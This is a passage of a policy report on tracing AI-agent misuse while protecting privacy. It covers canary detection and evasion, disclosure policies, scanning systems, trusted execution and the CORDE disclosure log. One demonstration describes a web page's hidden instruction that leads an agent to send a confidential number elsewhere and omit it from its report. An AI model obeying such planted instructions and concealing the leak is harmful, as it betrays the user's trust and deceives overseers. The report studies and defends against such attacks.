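Searching for exact strings worked whenever the strings reached the model, recovering every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's response. Some strings didn't reach the model, because agents often clean up or summarise a page before the model reads it. For the web test, the researchers plot results for the best eight of 30 strings. Simple clean-up tools kept almost all of these, and each still got through more than 60% of the time when another language model extracted the content first. In the hacking test, filenames and visible text survived filtering better than hidden fields and page metadata.

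Semantic canaries gave the following results with five signals planted.

| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewriting | Found after rewriting aimed at the canaries | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

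A stricter threshold, requiring all five signals on web pages, cut false matches from 10.6% to 2.0%, but the vendor then found only 86.3% of the marked pages. Planting more signals also helps. With nine in a conversation, the vendor found 99.4% of marked conversations when it required four signals. When it required six, it found 79.0% and wrongly matched 0.20%. Requiring six of seven on web pages gave similar figures, 76.7% and 0.23%. Even a false-match rate of 1.5% would include many uninvolved accounts if a large vendor had thousands of sessions open at the time.

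These figures are promising, but they probably overstate how well the method works. One small model wrote all the conversations, and real people's messages are more varied. In the cyber test, 3.6% of 150 sessions is only about five, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues ran no controls with matching lengths. The classifier may have found more signals in the marked examples partly because they contained more text, and long innocent pages might match more often than the table suggests. None of the tests used a real vendor's logs.

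### Operators who try to avoid a match

Chocron and colleagues recommend exact strings only for operators who aren't trying to hide, because deliberate rewriting defeats them. Semantic canaries survive rewriting well on web pages, which tend to repeat the same information in headings, menus and text. They do badly in short conversations with five signals, where rewriting aimed at the canaries cut the detection rate from 96.4% to 19.2%.

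Chocron and colleagues argue that evading detection makes an agent worse at its task. In a separate test with nine signals in each conversation, targeted rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. It also made the messages more than twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent will struggle if it loses a quarter of the account numbers and amounts it is told. In the hacking test, the same kind of rewriting cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six signals and from 31% to 9% with seven.

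However, the tests that measured damage used more signals than those in the table, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't show what an operator would lose by getting detection down to 19.2%. The agent also solved 46% of the challenges without canaries, so the canaries alone may have made it worse at its job, which matters if the agent belongs to an innocent business.

An operator could avoid all matches by discarding anything that might be marked. At the strict settings the researchers tested, the operator would have to discard 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of cyber sessions. Those losses would ruin a mass scam that depends on replies, but a patient attacker with a single valuable target might accept them.

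### Hiding the query from uninvolved vendors

If ten vendors take part, all ten receive the request, and at least nine usually have nothing to do with the case. The uninvolved vendors learn little from a random code, but if the canary is a passage from Ben's own messages, they learn something about Ben and about a police investigation.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find out which items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Google has used a related method to check whether a password appears in a collection of stolen ones without seeing the password. In the following example, each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

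1. The police and the vendor use the same hash function to turn text into numbers. The canary becomes 4. Two strings in the vendor's log become 4 and 9.
2. The police raise 4 to a secret power, 3, which gives 18. They send 18 to the vendor.
3. The vendor raises 18 to its own secret power, 5, and returns the answer, 3. It also raises its own two numbers to the power 5 and sends the results, 12 and 8, in random order.
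4. The police raise 12 and 8 to the power 3 and get 3 and 6. One of them equals the 3 that the vendor returned, so the canary is in the log.

The method works because (4³)⁵ and (4⁵)³ are the same number. With realistic numbers, neither side can undo the other's secret exponent. The vendor never sees the canary, and the police learn only that there is a match. They can then make an ordinary request to that vendor and not to the other nine.

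Each search would take noticeable computation and bandwidth, because a canary can start anywhere in a text. With 10,000 active sessions of 20,000 tokens each, the vendor would have to process about 200 million overlapping strings. At 50 microseconds per string, that would take one processor core almost three hours, and the vendor would have to send 6.4 GB of data for a single request.

If the text is a random code, the police can use a much simpler method. They can send the code's hash, and each vendor can hash the strings in its own log and compare. A vendor without a match can't recover the code from the hash, because the code is too unpredictable to guess. Private set intersection is worth the extra work only when the text is guessable, as Ben's messages might be. Private set intersection suits semantic canaries less well, since the vendor would have to run every classifier on every session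 and then use a variant that reveals only whether at least m signals match.

Hiding the query also has a serious drawback, because a vendor that can't see what it is searching for can't refuse to search for a protest slogan. Someone else, such as a judge, would have to read the canary and confirm that the disguised number corresponds to it. Without that check, private set intersection would protect Ben's privacy from the vendors but let a dishonest government run searches that no vendor could object to.

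### Rules for making a request

The canary protocol doesn't determine who may use it. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many each authority can make, and record every request for audit. They also want the vendor to review a match through its abuse or legal process before acting on it, using a threshold based on how much harm a false match would do.

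Each request should be authenticated, because hackers posing as police officers have used forged emergency requests to obtain user data from Apple and Meta. The request should also give the legal basis, the harm, and the reason to think that this agent read this content at this time. Someone outside the investigating team should approve it. A second reviewer at the vendor could do this for a search that ends in a warning to the operator, but a request for a name should normally go to a judge.

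Limiting the number of requests achieves little unless the time window each one covers is also limited. An authority that makes 20 requests a month with five-minute windows exposes 100 minutes of traffic, or about 0.2% of the month. With day-long windows, the same 20 requests would expose two-thirds of the month. The audit record should therefore include the length of each window and the number of sessions searched, and an outside inspector should be able to compare that record with the authority's own.

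The secrecy that Chocron and colleagues want for each request could be temporary. The vendor could tell the operator once the risk has passed, or after a fixed period that only a judge can extend, so that an innocent operator could appeal. Account bans suggest that appeals are worth having. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals (about 3.5% of bans) and reversed 42,000 bans (roughly one for every ten appeals).

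The vendor should also reveal only what is needed to deal with the harm. Most accounts on a long list of candidates would belong to people who had done nothing wrong, so the vendor should examine the list itself where it can, and tell a platform's abuse team only that it has acted.

### What police can obtain now

OpenAI's policy on government requests took effect on January 1, 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic publishes a shorter policy. The figures in the last row exclude requests to preserve data.

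| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Names and account details | Subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent | Valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant |
| Prompts and responses | Warrant or equivalent | Valid legal process, such as a warrant |
| Emergencies | May disclose to prevent death or serious injury | May disclose to avert imminent physical harm or death |
| Notice to the user | Before disclosure, with exceptions; later if a legal ban on notice expires | Yes, unless the law forbids it or in rare cases such as emergencies |
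| Requests, July to December 2025 | 309, of which 209 led to disclosure | 22, of which 9 led to disclosure |

These are OpenAI's rules for American authorities. Its Irish company, which serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, requires an order authorised by a judge.

Neither policy fits a canary search well. OpenAI requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which an investigator still looking for the account can't do. In the dark-web case, OpenAI nevertheless answered a warrant that identified the account only by its text. OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days at a government's request, and for another 90 if asked again, but investigators may not be able to use this until they know which account to preserve.

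Anthropic generally tells anyone who wants data about a business customer to ask that customer first. This works well if an honest company's agent has malfunctioned, but if the customer is running a scam, the request would warn them.

Both policies are also written for government requests. The protocol would let a platform's abuse team make requests, but neither company describes a way for such a team to have an agent traced. A private victim would have to go through the civil courts, and OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users, where legally possible and appropriate, before it discloses anything in a civil case.

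The number of requests is growing quickly. OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026, about 11 times as many. Of these, 146 sought content and 28 were emergency requests. In the previous six months, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of 10 emergency requests, and Anthropic received no emergency requests. A vendor that reviews a few hundred requests by hand could not keep doing so if every victim of an automated scam sent one.

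Vendors can also disclose data without being asked. A critical post about *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, lists four grounds on which Anthropic may share personal data if it believes in good faith that sharing is reasonably necessary. They include preventing serious harm to people or property and dealing with fraud or other illegal activity. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as added "clarity" and says it applies only to consumer accounts. Protecting property and enforcing Anthropic's terms are much broader grounds than the physical emergencies in its policy on government requests.

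### The Tumbler Ridge account

The hardest decision about voluntary disclosure so far involved a person using a chatbot rather than an agent. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, which human reviewers then examined. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence and that staff discussed whether to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

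O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. When OpenAI banned the account, it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required before contacting the police. It had since relaxed those criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

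OpenAI had the text and the account, and a reviewer had looked at them, so better attribution would not have changed its first decision. OpenAI had to decide how much danger justifies telling the police about a customer. The second account also shows the limits of suspension as a discreet response, because a suspended user can open another account unless the vendor recognises them.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Automated systems flag activity, trained staff read it in context, and the most serious cases are investigated further, with mental-health and behavioural experts helping on difficult judgements. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method or a time. A more flexible threshold should help identify more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but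 it will also lead the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on September 21, 2026. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province alleges reviewers recommended telling the police and the company's leaders refused. No court had tested the claim at that point. The province had also asked for the chats, and OpenAI had declined to provide them. OpenAI's published policy would require a warrant or its equivalent for content anyway. This protects users in general, but it also means the public must rely on OpenAI's own account of what its reviewers saw.

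Canada may take some of this decision away from vendors. According to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission that could issue guidance on when online services should contact the police. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

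## Scan automatically and release only a signal

Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI's software flagged the account and then its staff read the conversations. Supporters of automated scanning would keep the flagging but drop most of the human reading. Software would check everything, and people would learn only that something matched, or roughly what kind of thing it was. Scanning can find abuse that nobody reports, because it needs neither a recipient willing to complain, as franking does, nor an investigator who knows when the agent read something, as a canary search does.

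Most people probably mind a program scanning their messages much less than a stranger reading them. Email users accept this kind of scanning from spam filters. Whether they should accept other scanners depends on who chooses what the program looks for and how much its output reveals.

### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

The most carefully engineered proposal came from Apple in August 2021. Apple wanted to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people stored in iCloud, its online storage service. It held the keys to those photos and could have scanned them on its own servers, as other companies did. It chose to do part of the work on the iPhone, a form of client-side scanning, so that its servers would learn nothing about photos that didn't match. Apple's *CSAM Detection Technical Summary* (2021) describes what would happen when Ann's phone uploaded a photo. (CSAM stands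 for child sexual abuse material.)

1. **Fingerprint.** A neural network called NeuralHash turns the photo into a short number. Unlike an ordinary hash, this number is meant to stay the same when someone has merely resized or recompressed the picture.
2. **Blinded matching.** The phone holds a table of fingerprints of known abuse images, which Apple has disguised with a secret key. The phone combines Ann's fingerprint with an entry in the table and uses the result to encrypt a small package, the "safety voucher", that includes a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple can remove this layer of encryption only if the photo matches. The method is a relative of private set intersection, and the phone never finds out whether there was a match.
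3. **Threshold.** Inside is a second layer of encryption, with a key that belongs to Ann's account. Each voucher contains one share of that key. The escrow holders' key was hidden in a straight line, which two points determine. Apple hides this one in a curve that takes about 30 points to determine, so a smaller number of matches doesn't let Apple see any picture. Ann's phone also sends occasional dummy vouchers, which stop Apple from counting her real matches below the threshold.
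4. **Human review.** Above the threshold, Apple can open the low-resolution copies of the matching photos and no others. A second fingerprinting method on Apple's servers checks them again, and then an employee looks. If the employee confirms the match, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Ann can appeal.

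Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches in 100 million ordinary photos. Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, when it set the threshold. If Ann has 100,000 photos, she should then expect λ = 0.1 false matches, and the chance of at least 30 is about

e^(−λ) × λ³⁰ / 30! ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶³.

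Ann would need more than five million photos before the chance reached one in a trillion. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If she took 40 nearly identical pictures of one scene and one matched by accident, many of the others probably would too, and the second fingerprint and the employee would have to catch the mistake. The calculation also leaves out people who construct false matches on purpose.

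Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, after strong objections from security researchers and civil-liberties groups, and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, its director of user privacy and child safety, Erik Neuenschwander, explained why in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign. He wrote that scanning everyone's private data would create new vulnerabilities for thieves to exploit, and that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Neither reason concerned the error rate, so lowering it would not have saved the plan.

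### Levy and Robinson's defence

In July 2022, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency, GCHQ, defended client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They presented the paper as their own views, not government policy, and argued that the debate over scanning had been too abstract. Online child abuse covers several distinct harms, and a technique that suits one may be useless or unacceptable for another.

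Matching image fingerprints can catch offenders who swap known images. Someone grooming a child writes new messages each time, so there is nothing to match. Software on the child's phone could recognise the pattern of grooming and warn the child without telling anyone else. Levy and Robinson also thought safeguards could answer many of the objections to fingerprint matching. For example, several child-protection groups in different countries could approve the list of images, so that no single government could add a political cartoon to it. Apple had promised something similar. They concluded that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations, but accepted that the designs needed more work.

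I find the argument most convincing

 when the person holding the phone is the potential victim, because a warning can do its work without leaving the device. It is weaker when the phone belongs to the offender, who can install a modified app that skips the check, much as an operator's software can strip a tag from an agent's output.

### Orders to scan in Europe and Britain

Apple's plan was voluntary, but the European Commission proposed in May 2022 to make scanning compulsory where other measures had failed. Under its draft regulation on child sexual abuse, a court or independent authority could issue a "detection order" to a messaging service, including an encrypted one. An order could cover known images, new images and the grooming of children. A new EU centre would supply the fingerprints and other indicators, and filter companies' reports before passing them to the police.

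New images and grooming are much harder to detect than known images, because software has to classify content that nobody has catalogued. A classifier that wrongly flags one innocent photo in 1,000 would flag about a million innocent photos a day on a service that carries a billion. Apple's threshold of 30 matches wouldn't help much, since holiday photos of a child could all trigger the same error.

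In November 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and limited detection orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion. National governments disagreed for three years before settling, in November 2025, on a text without compulsory detection. It would let companies continue scanning voluntarily and have the Commission reconsider compulsory detection later. Negotiations with the Parliament could then begin. The temporary law that permitted voluntary scanning was due to expire on April 3, 2026.

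Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content, whether users share it publicly or privately. Ofcom can also order the service to make its best efforts to develop or obtain such technology. Before giving either order, Ofcom must get a report from a skilled person and warn the company. To be accredited, the technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy that a minister has approved.

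In September 2023 the government told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible. The power stayed in the Act, though some campaigners took the statement as a retreat. Ofcom consulted on the accuracy standards between December 2024 and March 2025.

### From photographs to sessions

An AI vendor can scan prompts on its own servers, without putting anything on the customer's device. But one prompt often reveals too little, as Anthropic argued in defending its 30-day rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest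 an attack.

Agents spread their work out even further. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Software needs several days of traffic to recognise that pattern, but a customer with zero data retention doesn't want the vendor to store that traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by letting the customer control the records while the vendor's software scans them.

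### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. Customers with zero data retention keep the content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with customer-controlled keys that OpenAI's staff don't have.

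When the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the problem's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff still can't open the content, although the customer can choose to share it, for instance to appeal. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review and report them. OpenAI attributes this exception to American law on reporting such material.

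An alert that gives only a category and a severity reveals very little, but many alerts can add up. If there are 16 categories and four levels of severity, each alert can take one of 64 values, which is six bits of information. A thousand alerts could then carry 6,000 bits, enough for a 750-character paragraph, if someone had designed the software to leak. OpenAI published a white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, on September 22. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that the system limits the signal from each review to predefined values, but that the total disclosure over many reviews remains an open issue.

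In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers, reportedly including Microsoft and Databricks, and planned to begin the wider rollout to eligible business customers in September. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had zero retention, and their data settings didn't change.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system on September 1, less than three months after it introduced the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty with the rule. The company consulted more than 100 of them, including large American banks. Some said they wanted people to check the software's flags, but only their own employees, because outsiders weren't allowed to see legally privileged documents or confidential market information.

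Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The records are stored in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, access rules and audit logs. Flags go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review.

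The system reached public beta in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. According to Pogorelec, the system was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Each flag produces a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. Customers can feed it into their existing security software. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, so a victim would first have to work out which company to ask.

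Anthropic's promise has gaps that matter especially for agents. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features that zero retention doesn't cover, including the connector that links a model to outside services and the tool that runs code on Anthropic's servers, which can keep data for up to 30 days. If a customer's agent uses one of these features, that feature's ordinary retention policy applies to the data it handles. Anthropic's hosted agent service doesn't run sessions under the new safeguards.

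The same page warns that Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years "even with" zero retention. The warning doesn't mention Enterprise Frontier Safeguards by name, but it seems to conflict with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has moved to the customer's storage. A customer with sensitive data would want the contract to state which policy applies.

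Apple never launched its system, but it did publish a claimed error rate for the design. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so outsiders can't yet judge how much misuse the systems catch or how often they wrongly flag innocent customers.

### Trusted execution and attestation

A scanner can't find an attack in text it can't read, so it has to work on decrypted content somewhere. A promise that no employee can see that content could rest on company rules alone, or on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains how to run an AI model in such an environment. Computing directly on encrypted data would be safer still, but it was far too slow for large models.

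Suppose Ann wants to ask a model a medical question without letting the vendor read it.

1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and encrypts its memory. The computer's own operating system can't read that memory, and the hardware turns off the debugging tools that might reveal it.
2. As the software loads, the hardware computes hashes of it, called measurements.
3. Ann's app asks for proof of what is running. The hardware signs the measurements with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This is remote attestation.
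4. The app checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they agree, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated machine and sends the question.

Large models run on graphics processors, which are separate devices, so the protection has to extend to them. Some, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected mode. The isolated machine encrypts Ann's question again and passes it to the graphics processor, which decrypts it in private memory. An older processor without this feature can be attached as an extension of the isolated machine, but this takes more care.

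Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is trustworthy. Even if the program emailed every question to the vendor, the measurements would still match. Ann, or an auditor she trusts, has to examine the code and confirm that it produces those measurements. She also has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who stole its signing keys could forge any attestation.

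Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these tools can support strong safety checks without routine human access, and give better assurance than a policy does. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every new version has new measurements. If a vendor updates its scanner weekly, customers have to approve new code every week, and most will probably stop checking. A government that secretly ordered a change to the scanner would still have trouble hiding it from a customer who did check.

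### CORDE

An agent has to send data out of the protected environment to be useful, and a vendor sometimes needs to know what went wrong inside. Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany built a system called CORDE to allow both. Under its "confine or declare" rule, data derived from a user's prompts stays inside unless the system has first recorded, in a log the user can inspect, exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why.

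If Ann's agent wants to search the web, CORDE works as follows.

1. Before Ann sends anything, her app uses attestation to check the agent's software and to learn which log it writes to.
2. The agent's software prepares a declaration containing Ann's identity, the search query, the recipient and the reason.
3. A ledger in a separate trusted execution environment stores the declaration, gives it the next number in Ann's sequence and confirms that it has done so.
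4. Only then does the query leave. If the ledger can't confirm, the software doesn't send it.
5. When Ann asks for her records, her app includes a fresh random number. The ledger signs that number together with the latest position in her sequence, say 212. Her app checks that it has received all 212 entries with valid signatures.

The vendor can't delete entry 140 without Ann noticing the gap. It also can't record disclosures in one log and show her another, because her app checks that both logs have the same public key.

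Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the log with an agent that leaked a secret. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number, asked it not to share the number, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention it. The agent obeyed and reported only the opening hours, but the log contained the number. The vendor then asked a second agent, inside the protected environment, to read the saved conversation. The second agent identified the malicious instruction as the cause and left the secret out of its report, and the system declared that report before the vendor could read it.

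To measure how much CORDE slows an agent, they ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without them, a 0.44% increase. The agent sent 13,402 requests to the simulated services, and every one matched a declaration in the log. The percentage increase is small partly because the model was slow. Declarations took about 0.8 seconds per task, which would add more than 5% to a 15-second task. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE.

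A ledger running on three computers could record about 877 declarations a second, which Shiina and colleagues estimate would support about 7,300 simultaneous tasks. When they deliberately broke parts of the system, it didn't send data it couldn't declare. They don't present these tests as a formal proof of security.

CORDE's guarantee holds only if the hardware works as its makers claim, someone has checked the software, and the system identifies users correctly. It doesn't cover attacks that infer data from timing or from the processor's behaviour, or what a recipient does with the data afterwards. Shiina and colleagues also assume that a vendor won't declare a scrambled message that only it can read, because the suspicious entry would remain in the log. This seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to protect, but less so for one under a secret government order.

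If too many of the ledger's computers fail at once, users can also lose access to their records. They would see an error and be unable to tell whether the failure was an accident or a cover-up.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

All three systems protect the customer from the vendor. If the customer is blackmailing Ben, they protect the blackmailer.

| System | Who holds the content | What the vendor learns | If the customer is the wrongdoer |
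|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Category and severity of an alert | OpenAI can act on the account but can't read the session |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer | Not specified in the announcement | The flag goes to the wrongdoer |
| CORDE | Vendor, in encrypted form | Only what the system has declared | The wrongdoer can see what the vendor learned |

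OpenAI could tell Ben, at most, that it had received a serious alert about some account at around the right time. It couldn't confirm that the alert concerned him. Anthropic might know about as much. Under its older zero-retention agreements, it kept the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules, but it isn't clear whether it still does under the new system. In both cases the blackmailer has the prompts and can presumably delete them. A court could order the blackmailer to produce them, but someone would have to identify the blackmailer first.

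The vendor could make deletion detectable by keeping a commitment to each batch of records it sends to the customer's storage. The vendor would hold no readable content, but a court could tell whether the customer had altered a batch or failed to produce it. Neither company's announcement mentions such a feature.

The vendors offer these arrangements to approved businesses such as banks and software companies, so few blackmailers will qualify. Those who use ordinary accounts will leave the usual records. More likely cases are a thief using a bank's stolen credentials, a rogue employee, or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. The bank wants to know about all three, and alerting its security team is the fastest way to reach someone who can stop the harm. A software company that builds on Claude or GPT may have a criminal among its own customers, and it can look up that customer if it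 has kept suitable records. The weak point is a small approved company that turns out to be a front.

Ben's evidence could also go to the vendor's scanner, which already reads the traffic. The vendor could have the scanner look for a canary and return only "yes" or "no" for each session. That would answer Ben's question without showing anyone a prompt. But it would also turn a safety monitor into a tool for finding any text an authority supplied, and a customer would need attestation to detect the change.

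CORDE would at least leave a trace of such a search. Even a "no" is information derived from a user's session, so the system would have to declare it. A search of 10,000 sessions would create 10,000 log entries, which the ledger could record in about 11 seconds. Every uninvolved user could later see that someone had searched their session. The blackmailer could see this too, and might disappear before the police arrived. A modified version could hold back the entry for 90 days, or longer if a judge agreed. This would give investigators time and still let an innocent operator discover and contest a match.

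The log could also clear an innocent operator. Because outsiders can verify the signatures and the numbering, a company that Ben accused could show an investigator its complete list of outgoing requests and prove that none had gone to him. The proof would cover only agents running inside CORDE, so the company could still have sent the threat from somewhere else.

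## Build no standing means of identification

OpenAI's and Anthropic's scanners keep staff away from customers' text, but the software still scans every session, and somebody could later change what it looks for. Signal, many civil-liberties groups and many security researchers would rather not build such tools. Under their approach, companies would have no permanent way to find the person behind a message or session, and the police would investigate each case with whatever evidence it leaves.

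### The case against a permanent capability

The best-known statement of this view is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest. American and British leaders were then asking for a guaranteed way to read encrypted data. The paper is about access to content, but most of its reasoning also applies to systems that identify people.

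A government can order a company to use any capability it has, so a company that keeps a searchable log can be made to search it. In 2016, a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded records about a Signal user. Signal could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected, because it had kept nothing else.

Intruders can also use a standing means of identification. In 2004 and 2005, intruders turned on the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In November 2024, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. Critics also expect any such capability to be used for new purposes.

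Guaranteeing investigators access to messages would make every user less secure. Signal's app keeps changing its encryption keys and deletes the old ones, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last month's messages. Guaranteed access would mean keeping spare keys for every user, including the vast majority whom no investigator will ever ask about. Criminals can still move to another app or, in the case of AI, to an open-weight model.

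This reasoning is a very strong argument against keeping a month of readable prompts, which an intruder could copy all at once. It is a much weaker argument against message franking, which gives a thief nothing to read. It is also harder for an AI vendor to follow than for Signal, because a model has to read Ann's question to answer it, so a vendor that wants to know as little as Signal does has to build a special system.

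### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers the company built for AI features that need a larger model than a phone can run. The servers decrypt a request, answer it and then delete it. Ann's phone checks that a few servers run software listed in a public log, then encrypts her request so that only those servers can read it. Engineers can't log in to the servers remotely, and there is no general-purpose logging. Police who arrived a week later with a warrant and a perfect canary would find no prompts to search.

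Apple also tries not to learn who sent each request, although it has to check that requests come from eligible devices. It uses a blind signature, which lets Apple sign a token without seeing it. In this toy version, each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. Ann's phone picks the token 9 and a secret random number, 2. It computes 9 × 2³ = 72 and sends Apple the remainder, 6.
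2. Apple checks that the device is eligible. It then signs by raising 6 to its private power, 7, and returns the remainder, 30.
3. The phone divides 30 by its secret number and gets 15, which is a valid signature on 9.
4. Later the phone presents 9 and 15. Apple raises 15 to its public power, 3, and gets 9, so it knows that the signature is genuine.

Apple saw 6 and 30 when it checked the phone, and 9 and 15 when the phone used the service. With realistic numbers, Apple can't connect the two pairs. The phone first gets a long-lived token this way, then exchanges it for batches of single-use tokens and uses one for each request. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.

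Some abuse controls remain. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Apple can block a long-lived token and limit how many single-use tokens it issues. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at several million tokens of text per user per day. The phone also includes its long-lived token in the encrypted request. Apple says it doesn't yet use this token against abuse, but software on the server could in principle use it to cut off a device without revealing whose it was.

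That would need stricter checks than Apple had when Dittmar and colleagues tested the system. They could use the same "single-use" token between two and five times. The server also didn't check the signature on the long-lived token, so a user might have escaped a future ban by altering it. Each single-use token also contains a value derived from the long-lived one. The server that handles the request receives both and could work out which requests belong together, though not whose they are.

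Zhou and colleagues found a more serious problem for banning abusers without identifying them. Tokens they copied from one Mac worked on another, even after the second Mac had used up its own allowance. The service charged the usage to the first Mac's owner, who had no way to cancel the tokens. Apple confirmed the flaw and fixed it in macOS 26.2. Before the fix, a ban triggered by a thief's requests would have applied to the victim, and Apple would have had no record of the requests to help it correct the mistake.

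### Meta's Private Processing and Confer

WhatsApp users can ask an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest replies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a system similar to Apple's. The messages go to a trusted execution environment that Meta's staff can't look into, and the system doesn't keep them afterwards.

Models inside the environment may classify what users send, but Meta can't see the results. It even hides the amount of traffic to and from any classifier, because a change in traffic could reveal the result. This rule is much stricter than OpenAI's, which lets a short alert through, and it means a classifier can't warn Meta about a dangerous user.

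An anonymous credential shows that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app and lets Meta limit how often someone uses the service, without revealing the user's name. A relay hides the user's internet address while the system chooses a server, but for some features the phone then connects through Meta's network, and Meta may see the address. An internet provider can sometimes identify a household from an address and a time, though Meta still wouldn't know what the person had asked.

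Web searches are another exception. To get current information, the model sends a search query in readable form to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and says it doesn't link them to the user's identity. Still, 500 characters are enough to reveal a medical problem or a friend's name. Users can see the exact queries and turn web search off.

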